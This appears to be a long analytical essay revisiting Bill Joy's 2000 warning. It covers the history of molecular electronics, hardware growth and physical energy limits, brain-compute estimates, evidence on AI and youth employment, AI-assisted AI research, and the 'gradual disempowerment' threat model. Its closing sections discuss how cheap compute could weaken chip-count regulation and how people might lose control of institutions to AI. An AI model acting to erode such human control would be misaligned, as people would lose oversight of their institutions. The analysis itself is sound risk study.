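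The team laid down 400 parallel silicon wires, covered them with a single layer of rotaxane, and placed 400 titanium wires across them at right angles. Each of the 160,000 crossings held a few hundred molecules and stored one bit. The wires were 16 nanometres wide and 33 nanometres apart from centre to centre, so the memory was about the size of a white blood cell. At 100 billion bits per square centimetre, it was nearly 70 times as dense as the computer memory then on sale. The industry's planners did not expect cells that small until about 2020.

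This layout, a crossbar, suits imperfect parts. Each crossing is identified by its two wires, so a computer can test every bit, list the bad ones and avoid them. HP had already built a conventional machine called Teramac that worked despite nearly a quarter of a million hardware defects. Crossbars are also fairly easy to make. *Nanoscale molecular-switch crossbar circuits* (2003), an earlier HP paper, notes that makers can stamp the wires with a mould, which may avoid the damage that high-energy electron beams would do to the molecules.

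The test results were much less impressive than the density. The wires were too close together for ordinary contacts, so the researchers tested 128 groups of crossings, well under 1 per cent of the circuit. About half of the groups responded in some way, although part of that response may have been current leaking through neighbouring crossings. Only about a quarter qualified as good bits, under a lenient test that required the "1" current to be about 1.5 times the "0" current. The team used 24 of 30 good bits to store "CIT", the institute's initials. Most bits failed after about six cycles of use.

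Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled* quoted a Harvard chemist who called the device "a true tour de force". Heath told the magazine that the aim was to develop a way of manufacturing at molecular dimensions, not just to make a memory. By that standard the project succeeded, since the wires and layout worked at the intended size, although the molecules were the weak part.

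### Why no product followed

Contacts were the hardest problem. The metal that touches a molecule changes its electrical behaviour and may react with it. Stewart found that the oxide at the contact varied with the pressure and cleaning treatment during manufacture. Identical molecules therefore did not produce identical devices. The devices also needed wires, and lithography could not make wires small enough to reach each molecule separately. Paul Weiss, whose laboratory tested single-molecule switches, said in a Penn State announcement that the switches would not enter real electronics "until after someone discovers a way to wire them".

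Heat was also a problem, because the ring in a rotaxane moves back to its preferred station by itself, and faster when it is warm. A bit that lasts an hour at room temperature would fade sooner inside a hot computer, whereas flash memory keeps data for years. The ring also takes about a millisecond to move, which is extremely slow for a computer. Green answered that a circuit could switch many bits at once, which might make up for slow switches in a memory. Switching many bits at once would not help a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

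Molecules were attractive because they were small, but shrinking the devices made them wear out sooner. Large rotaxane junctions survived 100 to 1,000 cycles, while those in the dense memory survived about six. Green suspected that this was because molecules at the edge of a junction are more exposed to damage, and a small junction has proportionally more edge.

These problems outlasted the decade. *Printable logic circuits comprising self-assembled protein complexes*, a 2022 paper, still lists unstable molecules, short-lived junctions and large variation between devices as the three problems to solve. Its researchers built AND and OR gates from protein complexes under printed liquid-metal contacts. The gates worked reproducibly in open air, but they were much larger than silicon ones, and the researchers had yet to show that they could run fast.

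Yield, the share of devices that work, is so low in some laboratories that it hinders publication. *A low-tech solution to process entire metal/molecule heterostructure stacks into vertical nanopillar* (2026) recounts that Nature Materials lost interest in the group's earlier results because they came from only four working junctions. The group has since designed a chip with room for 1,512 junctions. Most single-molecule measurements still use a junction that the experimenter breaks and remakes hundreds of times to collect statistics, which is useful for physics research but doesn't produce a device that a manufacturer could sell.

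*Programmable self-assembly for scalable molecular electronic architectures* (2025) reports a possible way around the wiring problem. The researchers used folded DNA as a scaffold to hold a porphyrin molecule between contacts, and they claim the first indication that single-molecule devices can be made reliably at scale. The result would be important if other groups confirm it, but even this first indication came a quarter of a century after Joy's essay, which indicates that his timetable was far off.

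Meanwhile, silicon kept improving. Reed and Tour had reported fears of serious trouble as transistors approached a tenth of a micrometre. Chip makers passed that size in about 2003, and then changed the insulating material, stood the transistor's channel on edge and began printing with a much shorter wavelength of light. A leading factory now costs tens of billions of dollars, well short of $200 billion. Memory makers also began stacking cells in layers. Micron's 232-layer flash chip of 2022 stores about 14.6 billion bits per square millimetre, nearly fifteen times the density of the molecular memory, and keeps them without power. A molecular product would have had to beat a technology that was still improving and already had factories, software and customers.

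### Nanotubes, flat crystals and sensors

Engineers have built complete processors from two other materials that might succeed silicon. One is the carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms a nanometre or two wide. In 2013 a Stanford group built a nanotube computer with 178 transistors that ran at 1,000 cycles a second. In 2019 an MIT group built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors and used it to run a program that printed a greeting. Its transistors could switch about a million times a second.

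Molybdenum disulphide forms crystals three atoms thick. In 2017 a group in Vienna made a processor from 115 transistors of this material, and in 2025 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai made a 32-bit processor with 5,900. The Fudan chip ran at about 1,000 cycles a second. A current silicon processor has tens of billions of transistors and runs at several billion cycles a second.

By molecular electronics, Joy meant circuits in which "individual atoms and molecules replace lithographically drawn transistors", and neither kind of chip fits that definition. A nanotube is arguably one very long molecule, but the MIT and Stanford groups still drew each transistor by lithography and put many tubes in it. The flat crystals are sheets that engineers cut to shape. Even if a looser definition included them, these processors contributed nothing to the computing power now in use.

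The most practical devices with single molecules in a circuit are sensors. *Surface-modified CMOS biosensors* describes a silicon chip with about 16,000 pixels, each with two electrodes less than 30 nanometres apart. A short protein chain about 25 nanometres long bridges the gap and carries a probe molecule. When the probe binds its target, such as a strand of DNA or an antibody, the current changes. Similar chips can monitor thousands of molecules at once and detect events lasting microseconds, according to *Single-Molecule Conductance of Non-Redox Proteins*, a 2026 review. The molecule is a circuit element, as Joy described, but it is used for sensing, while the silicon does all the computing.

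Other single-molecule sensors are less advanced. Those that rely on the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope remain laboratory demonstrations, according to *Recent Advances in Single-Molecule Sensors Based on STM Break Junction Measurements*. Nanopore machines, which read DNA one strand at a time, are a commercial success, but the current they measure is a flow of charged atoms through a hole in a protein. The organic displays in many phones also earn a great deal of money, but their molecules emit light in films many molecules thick, while conventional transistors do the switching. Neither product is what Joy forecast.

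### Working out the million

Joy did not say how to measure "a million times as powerful". The easiest figure to compare is peak FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional numbers a chip can do each second when fully used.

A newspaper article on Joy's warning (Dixon 2000, *Manifest Technology*) put the speed of processors at the time at about 1,000 megahertz, or a billion cycles a second. Intel's Pentium III reached that speed in March 2000. It could do up to four operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, for a peak of 4 billion FLOP/s. A machine a million times as powerful would need to reach 4 quadrillion (4 × 10¹⁵) FLOP/s.

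Nvidia's B200, an accelerator for AI that the company announced in 2024, makes a suitable comparison, although newer parts are faster. The RTX 5090 is a graphics card that Nvidia has sold for home computers since 2025. Dividing the peak rates in Nvidia's specifications by 4 billion gives these results:

| Chip | Bits in each number | Peak FLOP/s | Multiple of the Pentium III |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 32 | 75 trillion | about 19,000 |
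| B200 | 16 | 2,250 trillion | about 560,000 |
| B200 | 8 | 4,500 trillion | about 1.1 million |
| B200 | 4 | 9,000 trillion | about 2.3 million |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 105 trillion | about 26,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 4 | 1,680 trillion | about 420,000 |

(Nvidia often advertises double the low-precision rates by counting a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The table leaves it out.)

The B200 is more than a million times as fast as the Pentium III only when it works with very short numbers. A 4-bit number can take just 16 different values, too few for simulating the weather or keeping accounts. That is often good enough for running a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, because the answer depends on a great many rough quantities added together. The low-precision figures are therefore relevant to the purpose that worried Joy, but they somewhat overstate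 the B200's advantage, since the Pentium III could also run faster, perhaps twice as fast, on short whole numbers.

The B200 is a data-centre chip that costs far more and uses far more power than the Pentium III. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a chip in the Blackwell family, which includes the B200, at $30,000 to $40,000. Intel charged computer makers $990 for the Pentium III. The B200 draws about 1,000 watts, against about 30 for the Pentium III. The gain at 8 bits is therefore only about 30,000-fold per dollar or per watt, before adjusting for inflation.

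The RTX 5090, at $1,999, is a fairer comparison on price, but it falls short of a millionfold gain at every precision. Most people own much weaker hardware. Microsoft requires laptops with its Copilot+ label to have an AI processor capable of 40 trillion operations a second on short numbers, which is 10,000 times the Pentium III's peak.

Peak arithmetic also overstates the improvement in most other work. The B200 can fetch data from its memory only about 7,500 times as fast as a good home computer of 2000, so it often has to wait for data. Cycle speeds have risen only about sixfold, even in the fastest desktop processors. A program that has to do its steps in order has therefore gained far less than one that can be split into thousands of parallel pieces. Joy had once expected physical limits to appear around 2010. He was nearly right about cycle speed, which stalled in the mid-2000s because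 faster chips would have overheated.

Steady doubling every eighteen months toward the million would have made computers about 200,000 times as powerful by October 2026. The home graphics card is well behind that schedule at 32 bits and ahead of it at 4 bits. Joy's forecast still has more than three years to run, but so far he seems to have been right, and early, about the hardware that runs large AI systems. He will probably be wrong about ordinary personal computers doing ordinary work.

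### Where the power came from

The B200 has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, about 7,400 times as many as the Pentium III's roughly 28 million, and its cycle speed is about twice as high. Together, these increases give a factor of about 15,000, close to the measured gain of 19,000 at 32 bits, so smaller transistors and bigger chips can account for most of that gain. The further factor of 60 that takes the B200 past a million at 8 bits came from shorter numbers and from circuits designed to do little except multiply grids of them, and molecular switches contributed to neither gain.

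The failure of molecular electronics would therefore refute Joy's first premise only if computers had needed it to keep improving. Joy thought they did, as did Reed and Tour, who wrote that few if any researchers believed silicon would lead to "true cognitive abilities". Today's AI systems run on silicon, and they hold conversations and write software, though whether they have such abilities is open to dispute. Joy was wrong about the cause, but a narrower version of his premise is correct, because the computing power available for AI has grown about as much as he said it would, while computing power in general has not.

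The mistake matters more for his remedy. He wanted scientists to consider giving up dangerous lines of research, and it was molecular electronics that had changed his mind. If they had abandoned it in 2000, the world would have lost some remarkable laboratory circuits, a few sensors and perhaps the memristor, but the chips that now run AI would have arrived at about the same time.

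## How much further could molecular computing go, and would it make AI more dangerous?

Silicon supplied the computing power that Joy had expected from molecules. Molecular computers would matter to his argument now only if they could far outperform silicon, but heat eventually becomes a problem for every computer.

### The least heat a computer can give off

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases, however engineers build it. A box containing a single gas molecule illustrates why. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule stores a 0 if it is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. Erasing this bit means leaving the molecule on the left, wherever it was before. To do this, someone removes the partition, letting the molecule roam the whole box, and slowly pushes a piston in from the right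 as far as the middle.

A gas of one molecule in a volume V presses on the piston with pressure kT/V, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from the full volume to half of it, gives the work:

E = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter than before, so all of this work has gone into the surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, which is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

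Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts and can do 9,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Each operation takes about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 39 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The real gap is much smaller, because each operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an efficient chip would have to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch erases one bit, the B200 uses 13,000 to 1.3 million times the minimum energy.

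The need for reliability narrows the gap further. If only kT ln 2 of energy separated a 0 from a 1, heat would keep flipping the bit at random. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit.

The limit falls with temperature, so a very cold computer can erase bits with less energy. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reported on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and uses about five times the minimum. But a refrigerator must pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even an ideal one would use about 74 joules for each joule it removed at that temperature, and real ones use more, so the total energy to erase a bit is again at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

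### How far silicon can still go

Nearly all processors use CMOS, the standard way of building logic circuits from complementary pairs of silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated how efficient CMOS could become and found that much of the energy goes into wires. Sending a signal means charging a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. The charge that a centimetre of wire needs at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007, so designers can save energy mainly by shortening the wires or lowering the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 volts, the lowest the researchers considered realistic, would cut the energy needed to charge a wire 49-fold.

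Their central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that preceded the B200. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. Such a chip would be about 130 times as efficient as the B200 at 16 bits and 520 times as efficient at 4 bits. These figures differ because the researchers assume that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, whereas on the B200 it needs a quarter. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain over the H100 would take until the mid-2040s.

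The estimate excludes engineered nanomaterials, so it doesn't cover circuits made of molecules. Smaller switches would sit closer together and need shorter wires, but they would still need enough energy to switch reliably. If an operation took only 30 switches at the lowest plausible energy, and the wires used no energy, a chip could do 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, about 120,000 times the B200's efficiency. This is a rough ceiling for molecular switches too, as long as they dissipate the energy of each switch as today's chips do.

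### Computing with sliding rods

Drexler's *Nanosystems* contains a design for a mechanical computer called rod logic. Its rods are a few atoms thick and slide in channels, and the position of a rod stands for 0 or 1. Each rod carries small knobs, and where two rods cross, a knob on the first can block a knob on the second. A drive pulls on the second rod through a spring. If the first rod's knob is in the way, the second rod stays put and the spring stretches. Otherwise, the second rod slides. One rod therefore controls another, much as a voltage controls a transistor.

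A rod that crosses several input rods can slide only if none of them blocks it. If the designer places the knobs so that each input blocks the rod at 0 but not at 1, the rod computes AND. If each input blocks it at 1 instead, the rod slides only when every input is 0, so it computes NOR. Combinations of NOR gates can carry out any digital calculation.

Drexler's benchmark design has a million of these crossings, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers to store results, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a survey of proposed medical nanomachines. It would fit in a cube 400 nanometres on each side, run at about a billion cycles a second and use about 60 nanowatts. The Pentium III, a more complex processor, used 500 million times as much power to run at the same speed.

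In *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules*, the computer scientist Merkle (1989) put the heat from each crossing at about 10⁻²¹ joules, a third of the Landauer limit. This breaks no law of physics, because the limit applies only to erasing information. The machine later slides each rod back and the spring returns most of the energy, so an ordinary movement erases nothing. A register erases information when it takes a new value. If the machine erased one bit in each of the 10,000 registers every cycle, Landauer's principle alone would account for 29 of the 60 nanowatts.

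About 17 billion of these computers could run on the power that one B200 uses. If each did one simple operation per cycle, together they would do nearly 2,000 times as many operations a second as the B200 does at 4 bits. They would fit into about a cubic millimetre, but nobody knows how to remove a kilowatt of heat from a volume that small. A designer would have to spread them out and cool them, so the whole machine would be much bigger. All these figures come from calculations. Nobody has built any rod logic, and doing so would take atomically precise manufacturing.

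### Computing without erasing

Rod logic saves energy by undoing its own movements, and electronic circuits could in principle do the same. An ordinary computer that adds 2 and 2 keeps only the 4, which could also have come from 1 and 3, so it has lost information. Landauer considered a computer that never erased anything, but gave up on the idea because its records would soon fill its memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to its original state. This takes about twice as long, though Bennett later found better compromises between time and memory.

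Reversible computing is of practical interest because it could save far more than the Landauer limit. Present chips waste thousands of times that much energy on every switch. They charge a wire to store a 1 and drain it to store a 0, and the energy becomes heat. A circuit could instead return the charge to the power supply for reuse, but only along a path that depends on the bit's value. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing reversible chips, explains that this path no longer exists once the circuit has lost that value. Erasing a bit therefore wastes the full energy of a switch.

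The circuit must also move the charge slowly. Charging a wire abruptly to a voltage V wastes ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance. Raising the voltage steadily over a time t wastes about (RC/t) × CV², where R is the resistance of the charging path. Taking twice as long halves the loss, so two chips at half speed could do the work of one at full speed for half the energy. This requires work that splits into parallel parts, as most AI calculations do.

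*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made test chips on this principle and that many of the chips worked, but none became a product. DeBenedictis mainly blames the coils that catch the returning energy, because they lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting coils, which have to be kept very cold. One layer of them would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a chip like the B200 would need hundreds of layers.

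The London company Vaire has come closest to a practical chip. Its first test chip, Ice River, has a built-in energy-recycling supply. Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, reported that simulations predicted a saving of half, and that the logic was deliberately simple, consisting of adders and registers that shift bits along. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is a 1.4-fold improvement in energy efficiency. Vaire planned Ice River as the first in a series of test chips, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*.

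The economics are also discouraging for now. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If reversible chips cost the same, buying a second chip and running both at half speed would cost an extra $30,000 and save $1,500 of electricity. Reversible chips make more sense where electricity is scarce, or if chips become much cheaper.

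### How much computing does a brain do?

Joy's second premise was that computers would match the brain's computing power by 2030. Moravec's estimate of ten trillion operations a second came from scaling up the retina. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He had less direct evidence than Moravec, because nobody knows how much of the activity at each connection a computer would need to reproduce.

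The most thorough study is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, after consulting more than 30 experts, and compared four kinds of estimate:

- Counting the operations needed to imitate what neurons and their connections do gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a second.
- Scaling up from parts of the brain that programs can already imitate follows Moravec's method, and depends on how typical those parts are.
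- The Landauer limit gives an upper bound. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.
- The rate at which parts of the brain can send signals to one another limits how much computation they can usefully share.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹.

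| Estimate | Operations a second | B200 at 16 bits, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹³ | 225 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 2.3 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.11 |

One data-centre chip therefore exceeds two of the three estimates, and nine such chips together would exceed Kurzweil's. Joy's second premise has probably already come true without molecular electronics.

This does not mean that a B200 has a mind, or even that it can do what a person does. Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but for more than a decade afterwards nobody had a program that could hold a decent conversation on whatever subject a person chose. Programs improved largely because developers found better learning methods and used more data and computing for training. Searle and Kurzweil disagreed about whether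 a program that matched everything a brain does would also be conscious, and we can't settle that question by counting operations.

### Would a sudden jump in hardware be dangerous?

Extra computing power matters more now than it did in 2000 because there are now methods that can make good use of it. If the price of computing fell a thousandfold within a year or two, a developer could train much larger models, or run a thousand times as many copies of an existing one, without inventing anything. Testing and regulation would have had no time to adapt. More people would also have access to large amounts of computing power. Someone who can afford one B200 today could buy the equivalent of a thousand, which would cost at least $30 million at today's prices.

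Rules that depend on counting chips would weaken most. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. About 350 B200s, running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would need a year to do that many. They would cost more than $10 million and draw 350 kilowatts, so they would be hard to hide. After a thousandfold improvement, one machine would finish in about four months. The legal threshold would still apply, but inspectors would have to find a single box. A limit on how many chips a buyer may own would be useless until someone rewrote it.

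Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, assessed how atomically precise manufacturing would affect society and counted its effect on AI as a harm. They thought this effect was among the largest, along with those on the environment and military affairs, but they did not quantify any of them and thought the benefits might still outweigh the harms overall.

The argument's main weakness is its claim that the advance would be "sudden". A new kind of switch has to become a circuit, then a reliable chip, and then a product that factories can make by the million. Engineers built the first carbon nanotube computer in 2013, and such processors are still not on sale. Vaire was founded in 2021 and took four years to produce adders. Designers also need new software, which is why the *RENESIS* researchers wrote their own. A leading chip factory is also such a large project that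 competitors and governments would notice its construction.

AI also needs more than cheaper computing. A thousand times as much computing does not supply a thousand times as much human writing to learn from. Developers can get round this in games, mathematics and some programming, where a program can check its own results and use extra computing to practise more. This is harder when results can only be tested in the real world. Better algorithms need researchers and experiments, though extra computing would speed up the experiments.

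Electricity is a weaker objection, because more efficient chips would loosen that limit. But efficiency alone would not make AI drastically cheaper. By Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100, free electricity would have cut the five-year cost by only about a tenth. The cost could fall a thousandfold only if the chips themselves became almost free.

Atomically precise manufacturing is the only proposal under which cheap molecular computers might arrive quickly. Rod logic would need it anyway, and machines that could build such computers could presumably also build copies of themselves, which would largely eliminate the years spent constructing factories. Assemblers would then come before cheap molecular computers, as Drexler proposed, and the risk of a sudden jump would depend mostly on whether assemblers can exist. If they can't, a further gain of a few hundredfold from silicon over about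 twenty years is more likely, which would give governments time to change rules based on the number of chips.

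## Have more powerful computers begun to make people unneeded?

Silicon chips have delivered the computing power that Joy expected for AI, so economists can now look for the first harm he feared, the loss of people's economic role. By mid-2026 they had found no general loss of jobs to AI in the United States, the country that most of the studies cover. Employers there seemed to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. Nobody has properly measured a different harm, the loss of control over decisions, and the case for expecting it rests mainly on argument.

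### Young people in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how far a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could take over their tasks. GPT-4, one such model, supplied the ratings.

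Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. This fits two earlier national studies, from Denmark and the United States, which found no link between AI and overall employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it is still growing. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

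Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Departures from exposed jobs fell. Most of the people who lost out were never hired, so they would not appear in layoff figures. Base pay hardly changed.

The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic classifies each use according to whether Claude does a task for someone or helps them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mainly did the task. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 10 per cent less growth in young employment, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Occupations where Claude mainly helped showed no such pattern. The main result held when the researchers excluded technology firms and when they allowed for the rise in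 interest rates that began shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

The result held up less well in other tests. Among young workers, the gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed is 18 percentage points, but it halves to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. That adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach and could be affecting the jobs that rely on it. Nearly half of the fall in exposed occupations also reversed a pandemic boom. They had gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since.

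The ADP records are hardest to reconcile with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. From 2022 to 2024, the ADP records show a 13-point gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs, while the survey shows a gap of only about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the typical American firm, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early warnings and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

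Government payroll records offer some support. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, compares combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because firms hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately, before many firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot, which suggests that AI was not the only cause.

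Another Census Bureau paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), ranked college subjects by how exposed their graduates' usual jobs were. New graduates in the most exposed subjects became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into industries that pay less.

### Is remote work to blame?

The jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) therefore argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have blamed AI too soon for the fall in junior hiring. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Once they allowed for remote work, the link between AI exposure and this fall became much weaker.

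Remote work may plausibly hurt beginners most. They need more supervision than experienced staff and learn by watching senior colleagues, as The Irish Times (2026) explained in an article on the paper. Supervising and watching are both harder at a distance. The timing also fits this explanation. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the share of new hires who were junior began to fall in all four countries in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. AI cannot have started that decline, although it may have prolonged it.

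Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on the ADP records. Allowing for remote work narrowed their 18-point gap only to 15 points. Among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, employment of young workers still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

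The disagreement comes mostly from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and advertisements and defined "junior" by role, whereas the ADP study defined it by age. Payroll records count jobs more directly, but the ADP records cover only one country and a skewed sample of its firms. Remote work alone also does not easily explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, years after office routines had settled.

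The two causes may have worked together. A junior employee working from home receives written instructions and sends back a file. Once a firm has organised work that way, it can send the same instructions to a machine. Brynjolfsson told KERA News (2026) that AI is "not the whole story, but it's part of the story".

If AI were shutting recent graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June to August 2026 with the same age group in earlier summers, because unemployment among young graduates always rises in those months. The 2026 rate was 7.3 per cent, higher than the 6.3 per cent in 2022 but lower than the 7.8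 per cent in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026).

Official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but have stopped looking. Counting them added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but revealed no significant rise in 2026. Young graduates had not done significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. But Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work, which favours Lambert and Schindler's view.

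This result is compatible with the ADP findings. A graduate who wanted to write software but now works in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed. The result does rule out the more dramatic claims for 2026. Machines may have removed some of the better ways to start a career, but most young graduates were still finding work of some kind.

### Much more code, slightly more software

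Programming is the occupation where AI has gone furthest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many programmers who appeared not to use AI at the time might have been using it privately.

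Programmers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work unattended, produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They saved 2.8 times as many batches of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can install. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four large app marketplaces the researchers checked, but total use of new apps had not increased.

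The likely explanation is that a person still has to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra reviewing. Suppose that code C and human effort H both start at 1 and count equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

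Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent, because the reviewers do no more than before. If a machine doubled both the code and the reviewing, output would double.

People therefore stay valuable as long as some essential step needs them, even if machines do the other steps almost for free. But automating the last step that needs people would have a much greater effect than automating the first, so small effects today are not strong evidence that later effects will be small. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might differ.

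### AI that works on AI

Joy's fourth premise was that an intelligent robot could make improved copies of itself. No robot can do this, but AI systems now do part of the research that leads to their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings, so the index would be inflated if they overrate Claude's part.

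The rise has not produced a comparable acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical and safety report that accompanied the model that September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Simple arithmetic shows why both findings can be right. If 26 per cent of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace in this way would require half of the work to take no time. (The sum ignores experiments that nobody would have attempted without Claude, which could make the true gain larger.)

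Joy would worry about a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. If a 10 per cent speed-up leads to another of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, research ends up about 21 per cent faster and stays there. If each speed-up leads to one at least as large, the pace keeps rising until something else runs short, perhaps chips, time for experiments, or the attention of the people who choose what to try. The bottleneck in programming is a reason to expect similar ones in research. These would weaken the loop but not necessarily stop it, since AI developers are trying to automate those steps too.

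Even a runaway loop would be one of design, since people still run the factories that make the chips.

### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no machine ever rebelled. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of deliberate controls, such as voting or refusing to buy a product, and partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, while governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll tax supply roughly four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that is tax on wages, so a government that ruined its workers would lose much of its own revenue.

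AI then takes over these roles one by one. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, because the machine is cheaper or better, and an organisation that holds back may lose to its competitors. Once a state can get its revenue from automated firms and its security from machines, it has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Even without becoming cruel, it may stop putting them first when their interests are expensive.

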